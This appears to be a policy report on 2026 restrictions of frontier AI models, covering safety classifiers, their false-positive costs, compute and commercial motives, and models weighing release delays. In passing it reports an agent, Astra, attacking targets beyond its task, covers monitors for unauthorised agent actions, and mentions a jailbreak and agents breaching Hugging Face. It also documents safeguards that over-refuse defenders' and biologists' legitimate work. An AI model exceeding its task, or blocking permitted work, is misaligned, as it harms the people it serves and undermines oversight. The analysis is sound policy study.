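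Executive Order 14409, with its cyber benchmark and early access for partners, is aimed mostly at misuse. A review that starts shortly before partners get a model comes too late to prevent an accident in training. Reviewers could still find that a model tends to attack targets outside its task, as AISI did with Astra, and the developer could correct this before millions of people used it.

Withholding a model to prevent misuse loses most of its value once open-weight models match its capabilities. Isolation and monitoring stay useful after that, because a company still has to prevent accidents with its own agents.

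### What nobody has observed

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe, and no AI has caused one by itself. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that, as of February 2026, no attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon had taken place and experts disagreed about how worried to be. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project, bought the materials or made a dangerous organism on its own initiative. Nobody seems to have published results yet from a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models.

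The lack of attacks may have less to do with the models or their safeguards than with how few people want to commit mass murder. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, gives the same explanation for the rarity of terrorism in general, telling Transformer that most people are "busy." If would-be attackers are that rare, years might pass before anyone discovered that a model had greatly increased what they could do.

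A year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and another thinks the chance is 10%. After a year without one, an observer who had considered both equally likely to be right should give the first person only about a 52% chance of being right. But the second person can't treat that year as proof that restrictions prevented a catastrophe, since they already thought there was a 90% chance that none would happen.

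The case for restrictions depends on inferring what people or agents would do in the real world from what models can do in tests. For cyberattacks, this inference requires fairly few assumptions, because agents have already broken into real organisations. It requires many more for biological weapons. Someone would have to want to use one, obtain the materials, get past the safeguards and succeed at work that most of Active Site's participants couldn't finish. GovAI advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which makes sense because the next trial might not reveal a model's danger until months after the model is released.

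## What restrictions cost users

Most Fable 5 customers lost little to its safeguards, because more than 95% of sessions never triggered them, and a weaker Claude model usually answered in the sessions that did. Biologists and security staff lost much more, since the safeguards blocked a lot of their ordinary work. Nobody seems to have measured the value of the blocked work. The best-documented case is Hugging Face, whose security team couldn't get commercial models to analyse the July break-in.

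### What happens when a classifier fires

Fable 5's safety classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs that someone is distilling the model. When a classifier flags something in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the app tells the user. At launch, that model was always Claude Opus 4.8. It still handles cybersecurity requests, but Opus 5 now handles those about biology and chemistry. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user has never seen can trigger them.

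When a request looks suspicious, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run an extra check, which takes time, and the user may be able to retry on Luna, a faster but weaker model. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may check everything the account sends for a while, including questions on unrelated subjects. Astra has a further monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI warns that this monitor may interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through a developer's software stops.

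### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags as dangerous. Even an accurate classifier produces many of them when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier judges 99% of each kind correctly. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If its error rate on harmless requests were halved, it would still block about 50 of them for every dangerous request it caught.

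Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives when it made the buffer around dangerous cyber requests wider than for any earlier model. At launch, it called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block some legitimate requests because they are dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and someone making a weapon might ask the same questions about growing it. A more accurate classifier would help a patient whose question about a blood test is blocked by mistake, but the vaccine researcher needs Anthropic to check who he is and give him different access.

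### How often the safeguards fire

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects figures from independent testers, who reported much higher rates than Anthropic did.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer sessions soon after launch | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general intelligence index | About 8% |
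| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, a testing company | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because the tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. They also count different things. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session may be one short chat or an agent's work over several hours. If each step had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, an agent taking 200 steps would have about an 18% chance of at least one interruption. A company that runs long automated jobs could therefore see many more fallbacks than Anthropic's average suggests.

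Anthropic added a classifier on 1 July to end the government's shutdown. The classifier made false positives more common in routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no rate for them.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. Anthropic's account supports the complaint about coding. But the biology blocks had been in place since the June launch, so some users may have blamed the new classifier for an old restriction.

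Anthropic later loosened both sets of safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, interrupts coding sessions over cybersecurity about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

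OpenAI has published nothing directly comparable. When it began rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, it predicted in *Cyber Safety* that this would affect "a very small portion of traffic". GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that activity was harmful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra claims fewer unnecessary refusals than with Sol but gives no figures. The company also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted. Both may be true if the model refuses less while the separate monitors interrupt more. Unless each company publishes its false-positive rate, customers can't tell whose safeguards disrupt less legitimate work.

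### Security staff without special access

During the July break-in, the attacking agents left a log of more than 17,000 events on Hugging Face's systems. The security team wanted to use an AI model to work out what the agents had done, which meant sending it real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the model providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

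Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, Anthropic's fallback to an older model didn't help, because that model's safeguards blocked the work too. The attacking agents weren't blocked in this way because OpenAI was running them with reduced cyber refusals for its test, as SANS, a security training organisation, explains.

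It isn't clear how much time Hugging Face lost before it switched models. It was fortunate to have a capable open model and the hardware to run it; a smaller company without either might have lost days. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue has an interest in the argument because his business depends on open models, but the loss caused by the refusals is documented.

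Defenders also waited longer to find vulnerabilities with a Mythos-class Claude model than to get access to one. The Mythos hold ended after 63 days, when Fable 5 went on sale in June, but Fable's classifiers blocked requests to find vulnerabilities until Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, which extended the public's wait for this function to 147 days. Anthropic still sends requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing to its Opus models.

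OpenAI's work with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 for approved defenders, suggests what other defenders may be missing. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's protections. Google fixed the problem. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also reports more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, which it hasn't named, that could give an intruder more control. These results don't show how many of the flaws the public model could have found. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter write-ups. Excluded defenders may therefore be missing mainly a model that refuses less, rather than one that is much more skilful.

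Open-source maintainers probably lost less from the restrictions on finding flaws. Project Glasswing had already sent them far more reports than they could handle, and a public model with the same skill might have added to the backlog. They could have used help checking reports and writing patches, but nobody has tested how much a less restricted Fable would have sped up that work. Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without giving out the model, through its code-scanning product, Claude Security, which now uses Mythos 5.1.

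### Biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The August update restored help with health questions, biology lessons and some clinical work, but requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research or drug development. This restriction has lasted much longer than any of the year's holds on a whole model, but it doesn't show up in release dates.

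Anthropic's research suggests the loss could be large for some laboratories. Scientists often begin a drug search by designing a protein that attaches to a target in the body. When two outside organisations tested Mythos 5.1's designs for 12 targets, nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A laboratory that needed ten working proteins would have to make about 20 of Mythos's designs, or 67 to 100 designs at the typical rate.

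However, biologists without Mythos can use Opus 5 with similar design tools. Anthropic gives no success rate for that combination, so the real difference may be much smaller. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions. It had enrolled its first participants by September and planned to admit more.

### Academics and independent testers

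Scientists check one another's results by repeating the work. If one group uses Mythos to make a discovery, a group without access can't repeat the work. According to Nature, researchers have argued for years that openness about AI models benefits science because others can study the models and build on them.

Researchers who use Fable may not know which model produced their results. In the Claude Code programming tool, evaluators had to search a separate log to find the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so the same experiment may give a different result a month later.

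At launch, Anthropic also announced that it would weaken Fable's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. AI researchers could easily be among those affected, and they might mistake a weakened answer for the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of such tasks among those the company blocks.

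Anthropic also required all Fable 5 customers to let it store their requests and the model's answers for 30 days so it could look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to test the model because storing its requests would have exposed its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began offering some business customers an exemption.

### Users and governments abroad

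The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to Fable 5 for the same 19 days. The gap between foreign and American users was clearer at the highest level of access. Project Glasswing had included organisations in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, and said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners. Until they were admitted, a British hospital or a Japanese power company could use Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, which had fewer restrictions on defensive work.

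The longer-term effects are harder to establish. RUSI argues that the restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, and mentions a new British consortium that wants to develop a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. But governments had reasons for such projects before the restrictions. RUSI also cites Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February, two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos. There seems to be no published estimate of what foreign users have lost in money or output.

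### What the weaker model can still do

The safeguards hardly affect Fable 5's average on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and 74.92% with every refusal counted as a failure. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus's help and 55.56% without it. The fallback therefore preserves most of the value for someone who just needs an answer to a hard question.

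Opus is a poorer substitute on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. If that seven-point gap held everywhere, a typical customer with 5% of tasks sent to Opus would complete about 0.35 fewer tasks in every 100. A biologist whose tasks all went to Opus would complete seven fewer, almost a third less than with Fable, but an average over all customers would barely reflect her loss.

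Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can be compared more directly because they differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards account for the whole difference, the public loses about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

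Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily produce a proportional increase in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If releases rose by a sixth as much as activity, a better model that raised activity by another 12% would raise releases by 2%. This estimate is rough because the finding concerns AI in coding generally, not the difference between successive models. The pattern was similar in Glasswing, where finding flaws faster did little to speed up open-source repairs.

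Such bottlenecks reduce the loss for many users, but not for everyone. If a company can't begin testing a drug until it has a working protein, a two-month delay in finding one may delay everything that follows by two months. A better model next month can't help a hospital that is responding to a break-in today.

### The price of releasing everything else

Anthropic argues that it blocked so much because the alternative was to hold back the whole model. Waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, it wrote in August. The dates support this, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch and waiting for it might have delayed everyone's access by about that long.

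On that comparison, biologists lost nothing from the broad block, because they would have used an Opus model for their research either way, and they got Fable for programming and writing. An unrestricted release would have given them Fable for research too, but Anthropic considered that too dangerous because it judged that Fable could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. A critic who accepts that judgment can still ask whether Anthropic could have built the better classifier before June or vetted biologists faster afterwards.

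The defence is weaker for the 1 July classifier. It got the whole model back on sale, but only because officials had required a fix before they would lift their order. If Anthropic was right that Amazon's jailbreak revealed nothing that other public models couldn't produce, programmers put up with more false positives for almost no extra protection.

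## Other reasons access is limited

AI developers would have restricted access to their best models in 2026 even without safety concerns. Anthropic couldn't meet the demand for Fable 5, so it rationed the model by price and subscription, and it still does. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why it withheld Mythos Preview. In June it offered two versions of that model's successor at the same price, and withheld only the one with fewer safeguards from the public.

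### Too few chips

Every answer from a model uses chip time in a data centre, so a company without enough chips has to cap usage, raise prices or turn customers away. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its spending on computing was less than four times as high. It can't add capacity quickly because it buys it 12 to 18 months ahead. In February, Amodei said he had ordered cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

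The shortage is partly a choice, though. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget in those six months on serving paying customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. If the same chips can handle all of this work, moving a tenth of the budget for training, research and internal use to customers would have raised serving capacity by about a quarter. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split.

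A capacity shortage limited subscribers' access to Fable 5 from the start. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it planned to include the model in paid plans for two weeks, then remove it until "sufficient capacity" allowed its return. The export order interrupted this plan after three days. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it, initially only until 7 July.

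Anthropic extended that offer and then changed its plan. From 20 July it kept Fable 5 in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, while people on the cheaper Pro plan got a single $100 credit and then had to pay for each use. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic also cut general usage limits by a third that day, so even Max subscribers could use Fable less. People on the free plan have never had it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

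Chips were still scarce in those weeks, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder describes as similar to Fable 5 at a third of the cost. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that this competition made the original plan untenable, because customers had little reason to pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. He wonders whether the company would have to cut back on training to serve them. If he is right, the shortage was real, but Anthropic could find capacity when it risked losing subscribers. In that case, the government's request to hold back GPT-5.6 may also have hurt Claude users by delaying the competition that kept Fable in their plans.

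Anthropic has since bought much more capacity. It expects to have all the capacity it ordered from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the usage caps are just as tight next spring and demand hasn't grown as much as capacity, a lack of chips won't be a good explanation for them.

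### Price

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, so a job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens cost $15. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its prices as $8 and $40, which brings the same job to $12. That is affordable for a company that would otherwise pay an engineer for an afternoon's work, but not for a student who wants to run such a job every day.

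Many developers seem to use cheaper models for most of their work and save expensive ones for tasks that justify the price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

High prices exclude people, but customers still decide whether to pay, and prices tend to fall. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. A user who can't afford a certain level of ability today may be able to within a year, without any change in policy.

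### Protection against copying

Competitors can distil a model, which means training their own model on its answers, only if they can get those answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) therefore calls denying access the surest defence, and lists this protection among the benefits developers get from restricted releases, whatever their motives.

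With Fable 5, Anthropic relied on its classifiers instead, so that suspected copiers can learn only from a weaker model. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company strengthened this protection in Fable 5.2. Anthropic also considers copying a safety problem, because someone could release the copy without safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the classifiers also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can say which reason mattered more.

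### Scarcity and large customers

Project Glasswing made other companies want to join. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list, and that a few days later an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to ask how the bank could join too.

Restricted access also gives developers power over the companies that build on their models. Cursor, a programming tool, is popular partly because its customers can switch between models from different developers. If Cursor can't get the best Claude model, some of those customers may move to Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a laboratory with a narrow lead might earn more by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build products that competitors can't match.

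That would also eliminate much of the company's income from selling access, as Big Technology concedes. Altman rejected the idea, saying of the best AI, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". So far the companies have mostly acted in line with that statement, selling access to both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra to outside developers. The commercial argument gives more reason to worry about future models than about current ones.

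### Late launches in the European Union

European users have often waited longer than Americans for AI products because of data-protection or competition law. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and territories on 10 May 2023 but left out the EU until 13 July. In June, Ireland's data-protection regulator complained that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. When Google launched Bard in the EU, it said it had consulted privacy regulators.

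Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024. The Irish regulator had asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said that without them it could offer only a second-rate product. It launched a more limited version in March 2025.

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. American iPhone users got the first features that October, and EU users got them the following March. Apple was fighting the Act at the time, so it had a reason to make the law look harmful.

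The three companies' delays concerned personal data and access to a phone's functions, and they ended after regulators got answers or the company changed its product or plans. None of the companies said its model was too dangerous. The main holds of 2026 show little sign of such delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the American public too, and its announcement of Fable 5 gives no separate date for Europe.

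### Telling the causes apart

A company can have several of these motives at once and will usually mention the most respectable one. But limits on access should end in different ways and favour different customers depending on their cause.

| Cause | What should end the limit | Who should get access first |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | More chips, or a model that is cheaper to run | Anyone, up to a usage cap |
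| Danger of misuse | A safeguard that works | Users the developer has vetted |
| Fear of distillation | A filter against copying | Customers unlikely to copy the model |
| Commercial advantage | A competitor's launch, or a customer who pays enough | Whoever pays most |
| Data-protection or competition law | An answer from the regulator, or a changed product | Users in other countries |

Both computing limits and commercial interests seem to have shaped subscribers' access to Fable 5. Anthropic capped usage, gave better access to people on expensive plans, and backed down when OpenAI launched a cheaper competitor.

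Mythos Preview is harder to classify. It cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, which suggests it was expensive to run. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors the real reason for the delay was a lack of computing power, though OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those investors' money.

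The White House raised a similar worry at the end of April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse, but also that serving so many organisations would leave too little capacity for the government. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Even if Anthropic had enough compute for 120 organisations, it may not have had enough for the general public.

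The dates also fit this explanation, because the hold ended when Anthropic had a cheaper model to sell. The models it launched on 9 June cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and it described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger.

However, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model and the same price but different safeguards. A chip shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic sells one to everybody and restricts the other to approved partners. Ability to pay doesn't explain it either, because the price is the same, and neither does distillation, because Anthropic could have put its filter against it on both models.

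Anthropic's account of the launch also suggests that safeguards affected its timing. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic also reports that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyber misuse. It would have had little reason to do that if it had only been waiting for chips. When Anthropic did face a shortage, with Fable 5, it launched the model anyway and rationed it.

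Safety concerns were therefore probably the main reason the public couldn't buy Mythos Preview, though the cost of running it would have kept most people from using it much. Without those concerns, Anthropic might have sold it in April at five times the price of Opus, with tight usage caps. A bank willing to pay that price lost up to 63 days of access, but someone who would never have paid it lost much less, because an affordable version might not have arrived before June anyway.

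### Most firms weren't using AI

About 22% of American businesses used AI in July 2026, according to an analysis of a Census Bureau survey cited in CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*. The rest weren't using even the models already on sale.

Counting all firms equally makes AI use look rarer than it is, because a corner shop counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers also use AI on their own initiative. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey had used generative AI for work by November 2025.

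The holds don't seem to have deterred many firms from using AI. In the Census working paper, 22% of firms surveyed before the holds expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual share was almost exactly that. The survey measures whether a firm uses AI, not which model it uses, so it could easily miss that a company had made do with an older one.

A hold on a model's release can delay even firms that would not have used the model right away. If a firm tests every new model for six months before adopting it, a nine-week hold makes it adopt the model nine weeks late, and it loses as many weeks of use as a firm that would have started on the first day. But a nine-week hold in 2026 makes very little difference to a firm that will start using AI in 2028 either way, when it has trained its staff.

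The customers who spend the most also switch quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its stock-market filing came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. For these customers, a two-month hold takes up much of the time a model is worth paying for. A hold therefore mainly hurts a minority of heavy users, and an average across all firms is a poor measure of the harm.

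Slow adoption weakens the argument for releasing AI tools early so that defenders can use the best ones at once. A hospital that takes a year to approve new software stays exposed even if the tool goes on sale today, while a criminal can start using it the same day.

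## Models that weigh delay against risk

Holding back an AI model is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a disaster by enough to outweigh what people lose while they wait. Four papers from 2026 build on this idea. In each, the value of a delay depends mostly on whether attackers find another model, how much defenders repair, or how far safety research gets in the meantime. Nobody has measured these things well, so the papers are more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for judging whether a particular delay is justified.

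### Two ways to be wrong

A developer or a government can make a mistake by releasing a model that does serious harm or by withholding one that would have done good. The first mistake is much easier to see. If criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital, there will be an investigation and probably a resignation. Hardly anyone willblame a delayed release for an attack on a hospital, even if the withheld model would have found the security flaw in time. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to wait too long, while developers have a reason to release sooner because they lose sales every day they wait.

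Economists have studied the same two mistakes in drug approval. Thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, kept it off the US market by asking for more evidence, and in 1962 Congress tightened the rules for new drugs. But in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and described an American "drug lag".

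Drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI. A dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used it, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it and a regulator can withdraw it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth *B* each month, and a hold lasts *m* months. The hold costs *m* × *B*. If it lowers the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would cost *L*, it prevents an expected loss of Δ*p* × *L*. The hold is worth its cost if:

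Δ*p* × *L* > *m* × *B*

In a hypothetical example where the model is worth $2 billion a month and the disaster would cost $1,000 billion, a one-month hold is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of disaster by more than 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. A 63-day hold like the one on Mythos would have to cut it by more than about 0.41 points.

Withholding a model is harder to justify when some attackers can use another one. If those attackers account for half the danger, the hold must be twice as effective against the rest to break even, because it does nothing to stop them. It would have to be effective enough to cut the probability by 0.4 points if every attacker depended on the withheld model.

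The benefit, *B*, should include only what the withheld model adds beyond the models people can already use. When Fable 5 went offline, for example, its customers could switch to GPT-5.5 Pro, so most of them lost only the difference between the two.

Δ*p* is harder to estimate. A hold that moves an attack from June to July hasn't prevented it. The probability of an attack falls only if something changes during the hold, such as defenders patching their software or the developer building a better safeguard. If nobody uses the time, the hold still has all the downsides of delay but achieves very little.

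The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, less than American regulators use, the loss is $8 quadrillion. A one-month hold then breaks even if it cuts the probability of the disaster by one in four million. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears an expensive cyberattack can therefore agree about how well a hold works and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

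### Who a hold slows down

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides the people affected by withholding a model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the model's weights, distil it or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and software maintainers that have neither the money nor the contacts to find a substitute.

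Commey assumes that while an AI model is restricted, each sophisticated adversary and each defender has a constant chance per month of finding an adequate substitute. In his baseline, which he calls illustrative, this takes an adversary 1.05 years on average and a defender 1.43 years. The chance of having found a substitute after a year is therefore 61% for an adversary and 50% for a defender.

If the developer had published the weights at the start, the adversary and the defender would both have been certain to have the capability. Publication therefore adds 39 percentage points to the adversary's chance of having it and 50 to the defender's. If the model is equally useful to both, the defender gains more. But an opportunistic attacker who would never have found a substitute gains the full 100 points, which may outweigh everything else.

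Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights, but that many casual attackers won't. At his baseline, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

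| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then publication | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose which combinations to try. Controlled access won 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. It won in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

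His most useful result for judging a hold is the chance that a defender with early access installs protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders do this at a rate of *μ* a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, and the hold lasts *τ* years, that chance is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a 63-day hold gives a defender about a 33% chance of being ready in time. A year-long hold raises that to 70%, but an indefinite one reaches only 72%, because some adversaries find a substitute first. If defenders are slower and adversaries faster, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a year-long hold succeeds only 11% of the time. By itself, the length of a hold is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

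The weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, everyone with enough computing power got a substitute on the same day. The four policies also fit the holds of 2026 only loosely. Commey mostly compares hosted access with published weights, but both of the options Anthropic was considering for Mythos kept the weights on its own servers. It was choosing between offering the model to a few partners and selling a version with safeguards to everyone.

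### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats early access as a game in which the developer moves first. The developer can give a new AI model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or keep it from both. A defender and an attacker then race over a few software flaws, each taking one action per week.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait up to nine weeks for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. The attacker can also wait for the patch and compare the old and new software, which often reveals the flaw.

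Better AI raises each side's weekly chance of completing a step. With Mythos Preview, the paper puts these chances at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an attack, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. If both sides have Mythos, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, which is longer than the defender's average, but would still win many races.

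This explains the paper's main result, that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but not from everyone having a better one. When both sides switched from GPT-4o to Mythos at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, and defenders were hardly better off. When defenders got Mythos first, with a head start of the length that was best for the developer, the frequency of attacks fell back to 0.27.

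The best head start for Mythos was 168 days if the two sides fought over two flaws, and 84 days if there was one. Anthropic's hold lasted 63 days, which on these figures was three weeks to three and a half months too short.

That is a weak basis for criticising Anthropic, though. The weekly chances came from a panel of five "experts", all played by the AI model GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates to reflect disagreement within the panel, and a head start remained the best choice in at least 80% of cases. But five copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The researchers also had no data on the cost of delay, so they had to choose values for it. For Mythos, some head start was best at every value they tried, but its ideal length depended on the value.

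The game also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer lets them catch up, but for most of the Mythos hold the public could buy GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skills. When the head start ends in the game, attackers get the new model's full abilities, whereas Fable 5 came with classifiers. If the classifiers worked, Anthropic could safely have ended the hold sooner than the game suggests.

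Landolt and colleagues also treat all defenders as one player who gets the model on the first day. Project Glasswing, however, admitted only selected organisations and left open-source maintainers with more reports than they could handle. A longer hold would have benefited the maintainers only if they had received more help along with the reports.

### Slowing development itself

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers loss of control, a danger that withholding a finished model hardly reduces. He asks whether a regulator can promise both that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule. The second promise is meant to keep a rival country from taking the lead.

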